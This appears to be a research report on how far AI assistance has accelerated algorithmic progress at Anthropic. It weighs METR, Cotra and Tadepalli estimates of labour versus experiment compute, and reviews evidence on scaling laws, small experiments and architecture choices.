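
METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so all of it must come from faster improvement in algorithms. If algorithms used to account for two thirds of progress, as Greenblatt assumes, they must now improve 2.5 times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. If they used to account for half, they must improve three times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

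To get from algorithms to labour, Cotra assumes a Cobb–Douglas function in which labour and experiment compute matter equally, so each has an exponent of one half:

algorithmic progress = (labour)^0.5 × (experiment compute)^0.5

If experiment compute gets no extra boost, the labour speed-up has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms. She squares an algorithmic speed-up of two to three times and concludes that AI must have made researchers roughly four to nine times as fast.

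Her last step accounts for improvements getting harder to find. Each one takes more work than the one before, and faster research uses up the easy ones sooner. Growth in staff and chips was enough to offset this at the old pace but isn't at the new one, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the doubled speed.

Suppose labour and compute combined had to double every year to keep algorithms improving at the old rate. To keep them improving 2.5 times as fast, the combined input would have to grow by a factor of 2^2.5, or about 5.7, each year. Hiring and new chips still provide a doubling, so AI would have to provide the remaining factor of 2.8. Because labour has an exponent of one half, the AI speed-up would have to grow by the square of that factor, or eightfold a year. It would have to rise from 6.25 to about 10.5 in three months.

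Cotra reaches a similar conclusion, though she doesn't give these particular numbers. She thinks that after several months of faster progress, the necessary speed-up may be about 10 times, though substantially more or less is plausible. This is a serial labour acceleration, as if every researcher lived through ten days for each calendar day. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved as much by hiring more people, no matter how many.

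The weakest part of the argument is the exponent. With Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55, a labour speed-up of 3.5 to 7.4 is needed for algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. An exponent of 0.7 lowers that range to 2.7 to 4.8, and 0.3 raises it to 10 to 39. The more one thinks compute limits research, the larger the labour speed-up one has to infer from the same doubling, so the inference alone can't show that Anthropic's researchers have become ten times as fast.

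However, METR's result can rule out some very tight compute bottlenecks if Cotra is right that compute did not help. To double overall progress, algorithms must improve 2.5 times as fast. In the CES function with a labour weight of 0.55 and ρ = −1, no amount of labour can make them improve more than 2.2 times as fast. With ρ = −0.5, labour alone can double overall progress, but only with a ninefold labour speed-up. A true doubling from labour alone would therefore count against the lowest ceilings in the earlier table. For overall progress to be 1.4 times as fast, the figure for all developers' models, algorithms would have to improve only 1.6 times as fast, which every value of ρ in that table allows.

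### Twelve times, according to the staff

Cotra notes that her estimate of 10 fits surprisingly well with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put the uplift from the company's internal models at about 12. The company's fourfold figure comes from a March survey, so if it measures the same thing as the staff's figure, the uplift would have tripled in well under a year.

With Greenblatt's exponents and fixed compute, a twelvefold labour speed-up would make algorithms improve 3.9 times as fast and overall progress almost three times as fast. That is slightly above METR's confidence interval. The difference could arise because ideas have become harder to find, as Cotra argues, or because the staff are overestimating the labour speed-up.

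There is good reason to doubt survey estimates of how much AI speeds up work. In describing its own survey of AI users, METR (2026) says the worst problem with surveys is that people have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions accurately. Kwa mentions that engineers and researchers in a METR survey reported an average uplift of around 2. He also recalls a 2025 METR study in which open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. Some of that error came from inexperience with AI tools, which is hardly a problem at Anthropic.

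Anthropic's earlier surveys were weak evidence too. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and concluded that its staff survey revealed little about the level of risk. METR criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. An informal estimate of 12 probably has some of the same problems, but it concerns labour directly, unlike the capability index.

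Kwa's July estimate of about 2.5 also covers only labour, and is much lower than 10 or 12. It is for the second quarter of the year and excludes any help AI gives with work other than coding. If AI also made that work 1.3 times as fast, his basic Cobb–Douglas estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Better models since then could have increased the speedup further, but it would have had to roughly triple in a few months to reach 10.

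### A randomised comparison of two models

Controlled experiments would avoid most of the problems with self-reports, but they have become hard to run because many developers no longer want to work without AI. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR tried to get round this by randomly assigning participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, so that everyone had some AI help.

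Each participant had eight hours of active human time to make a fine-tuning script run as fast as possible. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually for a narrower purpose. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that Opus 4.6 users reached after eight, which METR reports as a 1.8-fold speed-up.

Because the task is fixed, participants can't inflate the result by doing extra work they wouldn't have done before. But the pilot measures only how much better one model is than another. For instance, if Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast at this task as they are without AI, and the two gains multiply, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast.

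Speeding up code also suits AI especially well, because anyone can check the running time. Suppose half of a researcher's work gains as much from the newer model as this task did, and the other half gains nothing. If the researcher needs both halves in fixed proportions, the newer model makes them only about 1.3 times as fast overall.

The pilot measures hours of human work, so the 1.8 figure applies only to labour. It doesn't measure whether people with better models find more improvements per GPU-hour of experiments. The task still has some bearing on compute, because a faster fine-tuning script frees chips for more experiments.

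### Did extra chips do part of the work?

METR's 80 per cent may also partly reflect additional chips rather than AI, as Tadepalli objected on LessWrong on 28 November. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more experiment compute, and some of the faster progress would then come from the additional experiments.

He uses Greenblatt's exponents, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company also raises experiment compute K-fold. Algorithmic progress then becomes K times as fast, because K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55 per cent of the gain and compute 45 per cent. Applying this split to METR's estimate attributes 44 per cent of the acceleration to AI (0.55 × 80) and 36 per cent to compute. The other 20 per cent remains unexplained,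 as Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, sets out.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but Tadepalli points out that experiment compute could still be the cause. METR also foresaw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. Tadepalli agrees, but thinks this is because Anthropic can keep adding more.

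Some of the interviews fit his account. One researcher told METR that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works, and another described running many more experiments at once. A third said that code was no longer a bottleneck and that only ideas and compute still were. These comments suggest that Anthropic runs more experiments than before. They don't show that its experiment compute grew K-fold, since the extra experiments may be small, or the staff may be using the chips more efficiently.

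Tadepalli considers three ways in which METR's 80 per cent could survive:

- **Extra compute is expensive.** The 44 per cent assumes that Anthropic can get more compute at a constant cost, which Tadepalli admits is probably false. At some point the company has to take chips away from training runs or customers. AI's share would reach 80 per cent if the cost of an additional unit rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of experiment compute. If labour and compute are complements, fast researchers need chips even more, and AI's share stays below 75 per cent even when the cost rises fourfold.
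- **Anthropic was slow to react.** AI's share would also be 80 per cent if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli would be "shocked" by this, because he thinks frontier laboratories worry about the allocation of compute every month.
- **Labour matters far more than compute.** An exponent of about 0.9 for labour would restore most of METR's figure. Tadepalli answers that AI companies spend less on staff than on R&D compute, which suggests a much lower exponent.

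The first two conditions lead to the same calculation. If experiment compute grew only by K^0.3, labour's share of the gain would be 0.55 ÷ (0.55 + 0.45 × 0.3), or about 80 per cent. For a threefold rise in productivity, compute would grow by about 40 per cent instead of 200 per cent. The calculation assigns the remaining 20 per cent of the gain to compute, which leaves nothing for the other factors that METR thinks mattered in late 2025.

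The reply to the third condition is less convincing than the other two, because researchers are hard to hire and spending shares therefore probably understate their exponent. An exponent of 0.9 still seems too high, but the spending figures don't rule it out.

Tadepalli's objection also leaves open what "due to AI" should mean. By his own account, Anthropic added the chips because AI had made its researchers more productive. Without AI it would have had less reason to add them, so all 80 per cent of the acceleration would depend on AI. But if somebody had stopped the company from adding the chips, the 36 per cent would have disappeared even with equally good AI. Both percentages can therefore be correct. The second comparison is the useful one for a government that wants to slow AI progress, and Tadepalli takes it as a reason to favour rules restricting R&D compute.

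More seriously, nobody outside Anthropic knows how its experiment compute changed. Tadepalli's explanation requires experiment compute to have risen above its previous trend, because laboratories were already adding chips quickly before October 2025 and the old pace includes the effect of that growth. Anthropic's total compute spending has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, but that three-year average doesn't show whether growth sped up in the last year or how much of the money went to experiments.

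Cotra's conclusion also depends heavily on whether it did. The table gives the labour speed-up that would explain several of METR's estimates, without adjusting for ideas becoming harder to find. The calculation assumes that algorithms previously accounted for two thirds of progress, that labour and experiment compute have equal exponents, and that the whole acceleration comes from AI and any chips the company added in response.

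| METR's estimate of the overall pace | Labour speed-up needed if experiment compute stayed on trend | Labour speed-up needed if it rose in step with labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (models from all developers) | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 (bottom of the interval) | 3.1 | 1.75 |
| 1.9 (central estimate) | 5.5 | 2.35 |
| 2.8 (top of the interval) | 13.7 | 3.7 |

If Tadepalli is right about the chips, METR's central estimate requires researchers to be only 2.35 times as fast, which is close to Kwa's estimate from code output. The staff's estimate of 12 would then be far too high. If experiment compute stayed on its old trend, the speedup is at least 5.5 times, and Cotra's figure of 10 is believable.

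METR's forecast for the coming year depends on the same unknown. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further in that year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. If METR assumed that Anthropic will keep buying chips as fast as its researchers can use them, the forecast is not evidence that labour could keep speeding up research with a fixed supply of chips.

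## How much can be learned from small experiments?

With a fixed supply of chips, labour can speed up research only by getting more out of each GPU-hour, most obviously by running smaller tests. At the earlier price of $2 per GPU-hour, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $19 million and one of 10²⁰ operations about $190. A laboratory with $1 billion a year for experiments could afford 53 of the large runs or more than five million of the small ones. If the small runs show which ideas will work in large models, extra researchers will have enough tests to run for a long time. Otherwise, each idea needs one of the 53 large runs, and extra researchers mostly add to the ideas waiting to be tested. Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier estimate of σ, about zero, is close to this pessimistic case.

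### From small runs to a forecast

Researchers predict large runs from small ones with a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's loss to its training compute. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. A simple version is:

L(C) = L∞ + α × C^(−γ)

C is training compute, α sets the height of the curve, and γ sets how steeply it falls. L∞ is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute the model gets, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

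Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ArchSpace*, set out a procedure for comparing a new design with an existing one:

1. Train both designs on the same data at five compute budgets, from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. At a fixed budget a larger model gets less data, so a careful test tries four to six model sizes at each budget. The most careful version also tunes the learning rate (how far each correction moves the parameters) and the batch size (how much data goes into each correction).
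2. Fit a scaling law to each design's best results.
3. Extend the curves to larger budgets and see which design has the lower loss.
4. Train a one-billion-parameter model of each design on about 160 billion tokens, to check that the advantage lasts and to test both on benchmarks.

At $2 per GPU-hour, the quickest version of step 1, with one run per budget, costs about $270 per design. Trying several model sizes raises that to between $1,100 and $1,600. Testing 16 combinations of learning rate and batch size for each model takes 320 to 480 runs and costs $17,000 to $26,000. The final billion-parameter run adds about $1,800. Somebody also has to look after the hundreds of runs in the most careful version, so cheap agents would make that version much more attractive.

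Forecasts of this kind can be very accurate for a single design. The Marin project, which develops language models in the open, registered a forecast of the final loss before a run of 10²³ operations, and it was accurate to within 0.2 per cent, according to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*. The 81 smaller runs in the same series each used at most 3 × 10²⁰ operations, or 1/333 as many. But the choice of formula mattered a lot. *Meta Models* (2026) reports that across seven larger runs the Marin team's forecasts missed by 0.018 on average, while an ordinary scaling law missed by 0.149.

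König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, mention a similar success, in which developers predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousandth of the compute. They find many more failures when researchers change the training recipe as well as the size. A scaling law fitted with one mix of training data, for instance, may not hold for another. They also point out that small runs alone can never establish that their results hold at larger scale, so a larger run is always needed to check.

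### When the curves cross

Choosing between two designs requires a forecast of each one's loss, and the difference between the forecasts may be tiny. Suppose an existing design has a loss of 1.8 + 1.6 × C^(−0.10), with C in units of 10¹⁸ operations, and a new one has a loss of 1.8 + 1.7 × C^(−0.11). The last column gives the compute the existing design would need to reach the same loss as the new one, as a multiple of the new design's compute.

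| Operations | Loss, old design | Loss, new design | Compute needed by old design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.40 | 3.50 | 0.55 × |
| 10¹⁹ | 3.07 | 3.12 | 0.69 × |
| 10²⁰ | 2.81 | 2.82 | 0.86 × |
| 10²² | 2.44 | 2.42 | 1.4 × |
| 10²⁵ | 2.12 | 2.09 | 2.7 × |

The old design performs better up to a compute budget of about 4 × 10²⁰, where the curves cross. By 10²⁵, the new design performs as well as the old one would with 2.7 times the compute. A laboratory that tested only at 10¹⁸ would reject the new design, even though it is better at large budgets.

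A laboratory that ran the whole series would see the gap closing and could predict that the curves would cross, but not precisely at what budget. A curve of 1.8 + 1.68 × C^(−0.105) differs from the new design's curve by less than 0.6 per cent at all five small budgets, yet it crosses the old design's curve at about 1.7 × 10²², forty times the budget at which the new design's curve does. For comparison, Wang and colleagues report that their fitted laws differ from the losses of the runs they were fitted to by about a quarter of a per cent on average.

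Small gains are even harder to detect. The attention layer from the start of this report, which saves 10 per cent of compute, would lower the old design's loss at 10²⁵ FLOP by about 0.003. An error of 0.2 per cent, as in Marin's forecast, is about 0.004, which is larger than the gain. Some errors affect both designs equally and cancel out in a comparison, but a laboratory can't assume that all of them will.

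Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found the same difficulty in a real case. Transformers contain normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. The original design put these layers after each main step (post-norm), and the field took nearly three years to settle on putting them before it (pre-norm). Lourie and colleagues trained 1,535 models with 4 to 134 million parameters to see whether small tests could have answered the question. Compute rises with the square of model size if training data grows in proportion, so training all of these models took less compute than training five models with a billion parameters each.

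Pre-norm did better than post-norm at the sizes Lourie and colleagues tested. When they fitted a separate irreducible loss for each design, the fitted curves crossed, and post-norm was predicted to do better at larger sizes. When they assumed the same irreducible loss for both, pre-norm was predicted to stay better. They couldn't tell from the small runs which assumption was right, because estimates of irreducible loss vary widely until the curve begins to flatten. They chose pre-norm partly because post-norm was harder to tune at every size. Their choice agrees with current practice, but they knew the accepted answer beforehand, so it is only moderate evidence that the method would have found that answer in 2017.

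Their other main finding is more encouraging. Many researchers consider models below about 100 million parameters too unreliable for scaling laws, but Lourie and colleagues attribute this to poor tuning. They saw no scaling law when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, a rough one with 64, and an accurate one only with 256. Good settings are rarer for smaller models. About 8 per cent of random settings came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28 per cent at 134 million. A 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on one GPU, so 256 runs cost at most about $500. AI agents could do this tuning, which few people would have the patience for.

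### Which changes carried over?

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) tested more than 40 proposed changes to the transformer in a single codebase, at about 220 million parameters. Most gave no improvement. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures and found that the best one can change with scale.

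*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) repeated the first study with newer ideas. The researchers, at Tencent, trained 19 modified designs and an unmodified baseline at 1.2 billion parameters, all with the same data and settings. They also retrained the baseline with different random seeds to see how much its benchmark score varied by chance. After correction for the number of comparisons, two changes were significantly better than the baseline and five were significantly worse.

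They then tried 12 of the changes at 3 billion parameters. Three failed to train, including one of the two winners, which broke down with all three random seeds. The seven promising changes that finished all beat the baseline again, and two known failures failed again. But the seven ranked in a completely different order. The best design at 1.2 billion parameters came sixth at 3 billion, and a combination that had looked no better than chance came first.

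So a test at 1.2 billion parameters seems to show whether a change helps, but not which change helps most. Even the first conclusion is less certain than it seems, because Zhao and colleagues trained the larger baseline only once. If that run was unusually poor, all seven changes would seem to help. The larger models were also only 2.5 times the size of the smaller ones, and Zhao and colleagues didn't tune each design separately, which may be unfair to designs that need different settings.

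The study also casts doubt on loss as a measure of a model's abilities. Sigmoid attention, which replaces the formula that decides how much weight each earlier token gets, had a loss only 2.4 per cent above the baseline, but its average benchmark score was 16 percentage points lower. Lourie and colleagues assume, by contrast, that models trained on the same data have similar abilities if their loss is equal. They checked this for pre-norm and post-norm, where it held. Loss may therefore be a safe guide for many changes but not for those that alter the output of attention, which is where researchers are looking hardest for savings.

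In two smaller studies, results changed with model size. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones. At 50 million parameters, a model with sparse attention matched a baseline trained with about half the compute, and at 110 million it matched one trained with 96 per cent. The exact values are doubtful, because sparse attention ended with a lower loss than the baseline at the larger size and so should have scored above 100 per cent. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) found that repeating a small dataset 36 times worked better than repeating it 24 times for a model with 35 million parameters, but 24 repetitions worked much better at 80 million. Small tests may be even less reliable for questions about data than for those about architecture.

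### How much of past progress depended on scale?

Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, which would be a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where this gain came from. They removed well-known improvements from a small transformer, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older kind of network, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes they hadn't tested raised the total only to about 76.

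They then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach a modest loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. The total reduction from all changes was a factor of 3,360. Measured logarithmically, 88 per cent of it came from two changes whose benefit depends on scale.

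The other scale-dependent change corrected the balance between model size and data, which researchers had got wrong because small runs misled them. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded that model size should grow much faster than training data, so developers trained large models on too little text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced much of the disagreement to details of method that matter most in small models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction was worth a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets.

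Gundlach and colleagues' own conclusion also depends on extrapolating from tiny models, so doubts about small runs apply to the factor of 352 too. LSTMs might scale better with more tuning. They report that the two changes still account for most of the gain if the difference between the slopes is off by 25 per cent, and they measured the rise from 7.9 to 29 rather than extrapolating it. I therefore trust the direction of the result more than its size.

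If the most valuable changes look modest in small tests, running more small tests may not find them. A discovery may also be of little use until the company has enough training compute to exploit it. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms improve capabilities only up to a limit set by training compute. Automated researchers could then greatly improve algorithms, but most of the benefit would arrive only as the company added chips.

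### How much compute did past discoveries need?

The transformer took little compute to discover. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute used in the paper that introduced each one. The transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which would cost about $75 on today's chips. FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention on GPUs, used about $1,200 of compute. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations because they did the same mathematics more efficiently, though some of these needed a short test on many GPUs at once.

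Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tested whether a legal limit on compute would have blocked these discoveries. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, or at eight H100s, would have blocked only about half of them. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The compute used in papers that introduce new ideas grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding papers that needed almost none. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1-fold a year in the training compute of notable models, so the experiments behind new ideas have been getting smaller relative to the frontier. This counts against the view that only near-frontier experiments produce progress.

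But Barnett counted only the published experiments behind successful ideas, which leaves out failed attempts and most of the later work that checked the ideas at scale. The catalogue also omits any design that did badly in its first small test but would have beaten the alternatives at a larger scale, because nobody would have put it into Llama 3. Small experiments have been enough to find many good ideas, but nobody knows how many others they missed.

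### What small runs miss

Some abilities appear only in larger models. If two small models both score zero on a test, the scores can't show which design would learn the task sooner. Researchers can instead track a quantity that improves before the score does. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a two-step method for forecasting a larger model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researcher first forecasts how well the model will predict the text of the correct solutions, then converts this into a forecast of its accuracy. One version of the conversion requires models that are already better than the planned one, which a frontier laboratory may not have.

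Training can also become unstable at model sizes nobody has tested. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023) compares four models. The largest, with 546 billion parameters, had sharp spikes in its loss during training, the one with 65 billion had milder trouble, and those with 30 billion and 7 billion had no explosive failures. Researchers can sometimes provoke such problems in a small model. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) cites a case in which doubling the learning rate was enough. Provoking instabilities in small models would be a good use of extra labour, but a spike in a small model may have a different cause from one in a large model, and so need a different fix.

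Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, is harder to study in small experiments. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to look for a method with predictable results. They fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted its progress up to 100,000. That forecast reached only twice as far as the data, compared with 333 times for Marin.

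Different methods also levelled off at different scores, and some that led at small budgets fell behind later. Calculating the model's final layer more precisely raised the highest achievable success rate from 52 to 61 per cent. Khatri and colleagues first tested individual choices for about 4,000 GPU-hours, because some became unstable in longer runs. Even these short tests would cost about $8,000 each at $2 per GPU-hour, so a laboratory can't run millions of them.

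Forecasts over larger increases in compute may be possible in simpler settings. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) predicted the results of runs with up to 100 times more compute in two test environments. In one of them, however, the best model size did not rise steadily with compute, so extrapolating from small runs could give the wrong size.

### Can labour make small tests more informative?

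Better forecasting would let a laboratory learn more from the same chips, and AI systems have begun to help. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) describes a case where Claude Opus 5 saw the first fifth of a training run, along with its code and settings, and forecast the rest with an average error of 0.045. With the loss curve alone, its error was 0.58, so most of the accuracy came from reading the code and settings, which is ordinary research labour. A laboratory that trusted such forecasts could stop a weak run a fifth of the way through. But this is a single case, and the model was predicting the rest of the same run rather than a larger one.

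*Meta Models* describes a statistical model that was trained on Marin's 81 small runs and predicted the seven larger ones with an average error of 0.009, half that of Marin's own team. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because the Marin team made its main forecast before anyone knew the results. The model's error also rose about fivefold between 10²² and 10²³ operations.

A forecasting method can save compute without always being right, as long as it flags the forecasts that are likely to be wrong. *Predictable Scaling* (2026) applies this idea to the models that choose content and advertisements for users. One of its methods estimates the final result of a test run that uses less compute, and how uncertain that estimate is. If the uncertainty is too high, the method rejects the forecast and calls for full-scale training.

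### Do better algorithms make the experiments cheaper?

Davidson points out that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve, but how much a laboratory gains from this depends on the size of the experiment. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that from 2012 to 2023, algorithms became 3,360 times as efficient at the largest compute budgets, but may have become only about 20 times as efficient for runs of 10¹⁶ operations. That is a 2.1-fold improvement a year for the largest runs and 1.3-fold for the tiny ones.

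The two designs whose curves crossed show the same pattern. Matching the old design's result at 10²⁵ operations takes 60 per cent less compute with the new design, but matching its result at 10²⁰ takes 14 per cent more. Scale-dependent progress therefore reduces the compute needed for large experiments, where compute is scarcest, but does little for small ones, which already needed little.

At the 2.1-fold rate, a lab that held its largest model's capability steady for a year could run about twice as many full-sized tests on the same chips.

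## Why are so few architectures tried, and would cheap labour change that?

Even twice as many full-sized tests would cover only a tiny part of the architecture space. The table lists seven of the design choices in a language model. Each option appears in at least one open model (one anyone can download) released in 2026, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*.

| Choice | Options | Number |
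|---|---|---|
| Cheaper layers for combining tokens | sliding-window attention, Gated DeltaNet, Kimi Delta Attention, Mamba, short convolution | 5 |
| Layers that can look up any earlier token | grouped-query or latent attention, each with or without sparse selection | 4 |
| Cheaper layers per look-up layer | 3, 4, 5 or 7 | 4 |
| Feed-forward part, which processes each token separately | dense, mixture-of-experts, latent mixture-of-experts | 3 |
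| Information about token order | rotary encoding everywhere, rotary encoding in some layers, learned bias, none | 4 |
| Connections that carry data past each layer | plain, gated, hyper-connections, attention residuals | 4 |
| Passes through the middle layers | 1, 2 or 3 | 3 |

Sliding-window attention uses only recent tokens. Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention are forms of linear attention, and Mamba is a state-space model. The last three keep a running summary of fixed size instead of a record of every token, so the work per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks and uses only a few of them for each token.

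The seven choices give 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 3, or 11,520 combinations. Some make little sense, but the table also leaves out many choices, such as the number of experts. Choosing among the five efficient layer types separately for each of 48 layers would alone give about 3.6 × 10³³ designs. These counts exclude components that nobody has invented yet.

At the earlier price of $270 for the quickest scaling test, a laboratory could test all 11,520 combinations for about $3.1 million. Careful tuning would raise that to between $200 million and $300 million, and one run of 10²⁵ operations for each design would cost more than $200 billion. Compute costs therefore easily explain why laboratories haven't tried thousands of designs at large scale, but not why they haven't done so at small scale.

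### What leading models share

*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 59 releases from 14 model families, from 2022 to September 2026. It also compares eleven of the best open models available that September. Ten of the eleven use only about 3 to 6 per cent of their parameters to generate each token, and all eleven have at least some layers that can look up individual earlier tokens. Nearly all are still stacks of similar layers that alternate between combining information across tokens and processing each token separately, as in the 2017 transformer.

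These models differ most in attention. K2-Horizon uses full attention in every layer. Kimi K3 has three layers of linear attention for each layer of full attention, while MiMo-V2.6-Pro combines 60 sliding-window layers with 10 full-attention layers. NVIDIA's Nemotron models mostly use Mamba. A few designs from late 2026 also change the order of computation, such as GLM-5.4, which runs its 28 middle layers twice.

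The variety of architectures is growing. Tan and colleagues found no hybrids, models that combine different kinds of attention or memory, among the releases from 2022 and 2023, but 9 among 25 releases from 2024 and 2025, and 17 among 27 from 2026. AI labour became much cheaper over the same period, but so did compute, and demand grew for models that can handle very long texts. Tan and colleagues chose which releases to include, so the shares are only a rough guide.

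The designs of the leading closed models are secret. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* gives about a 50% chance that one of the three frontier models uses recurrent layers, which keep a running summary of the input, but calls this "a total guess". Laboratories may also have tested and rejected many designs without publishing the results.

### What it costs to try a new design

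| Work | Labour or compute? |
|---|---|
| Writing and debugging the design | Labour |
| Tuning it as carefully as the established design | Both |
| Writing fast code for the chips | Mostly labour |
| Testing it at larger sizes | Mostly compute |
| Adapting later training and safety systems | Both |
| Adapting the software that serves customers | Mostly labour |

The established design has had years of tuning, so a new one with poor settings may look worse than it is. The careful tuning described earlier costs up to $26,000 in compute per design, and somebody has to start hundreds of runs, check them and compare the results.

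Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, is almost identical to the earlier Olmo 3 apart from its architecture, so comparing the two helps show what the architecture changed. It replaces three out of every four attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers. Interconnects reports that this roughly doubled the efficiency of pretraining, the main training run on text. The same kind of hybrid built with Mamba-2 layers did worse than an ordinary transformer, so a team that had tried only Mamba-2 might have given up on hybrids.

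Some of the gains disappeared in later training. The Olmo team reused its old recipe for turning the pretrained model into an assistant, and the hybrid did better on knowledge but worse on extended reasoning. The team's best guess is that a different architecture needs different training examples. A laboratory presumably can't count on its safety training carrying over either. It would have to repeat its safety tests and retrain any monitor that reads the model's internal activity.

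The software for running the model was another problem. Hybrids should save memory on long texts, but the available code for the new layers was slow and numerically unreliable. The team had to turn off some standard optimisations to get accurate results, and the hybrid needed more compute for reinforcement learning than the older model. Interconnects expected the open-source community to take another three to six months to fix this. The abstract of the technical report, *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), says there is still no consensus on whether new architectures are worth the risk and effort of scaling up.

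### MiniMax drops one design and adopts another

The Chinese company MiniMax has changed its approach to attention twice. Its MiniMax-Text-01 model combined full attention with Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention, and its M1 model also used Lightning Attention. M2 then went back to full attention in every layer. Sun, the company's head of pretraining, explains the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

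MiniMax's small hybrids matched full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, but at a larger size the hybrid was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. The team built new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but didn't know whether those tests would still predict real performance at an even larger size. Sun adds that harder tasks need far more experiment compute to tell a real difference from chance. The training data also keep changing, so an experiment on last month's data might give the opposite result today.

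For M2 the team tried sliding-window hybrids too. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the company's technical report, gives scores for one of them:

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99 | 99 |
| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90 | 72 |

A laboratory that had tested only short texts would have seen no difference. Later training didn't close the gap on long tasks, although the hybrid did better on some shorter ones.

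The sliding-window trials ran for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. M2 uses 9.8 billion parameters for each token, so by the earlier rule of thumb a trial of one trillion tokens costs about $110,000, not counting the extra cost of attention on long texts. Training M2 from scratch on 29.2 trillion tokens would cost about $3.2 million. MiniMax's entire disclosed R&D compute budget of $141 million would pay for 44 such runs.

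The trials used less compute because they continued training a model that had started with full attention, but this was probably unfair to the new design. Sun says that many of the patterns a model uses to find information in distant text form early in pretraining, and that later training can hardly change them. Training the new design from scratch would have been fairer but would have taken many times as much compute.

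Missing software also counted against linear attention. The team needed prefix caching, which saves the results for text the model has already processed, and speculative decoding, in which a component that needs less compute predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all at once. Linear attention was also more sensitive to low numerical precision. Sun thought all of these problems looked solvable, and others have since solved some of them. PyTorch's *Hybrid Models as First-Class Citizens in vLLM* (2025) describes work to support hybrids properly in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models.

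A year later, engineers were still fixing the details. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) explains that a Mamba layer's saved summary takes up at least as much memory as the attention data for about 4,000 tokens, so the software saves it only at widely spaced points. To make prefix caching and speculative decoding work well together, the Nemotron team had to store an extra summary near the point where the model resumes. This work takes skill but little compute, so cheap labour would help a lot.

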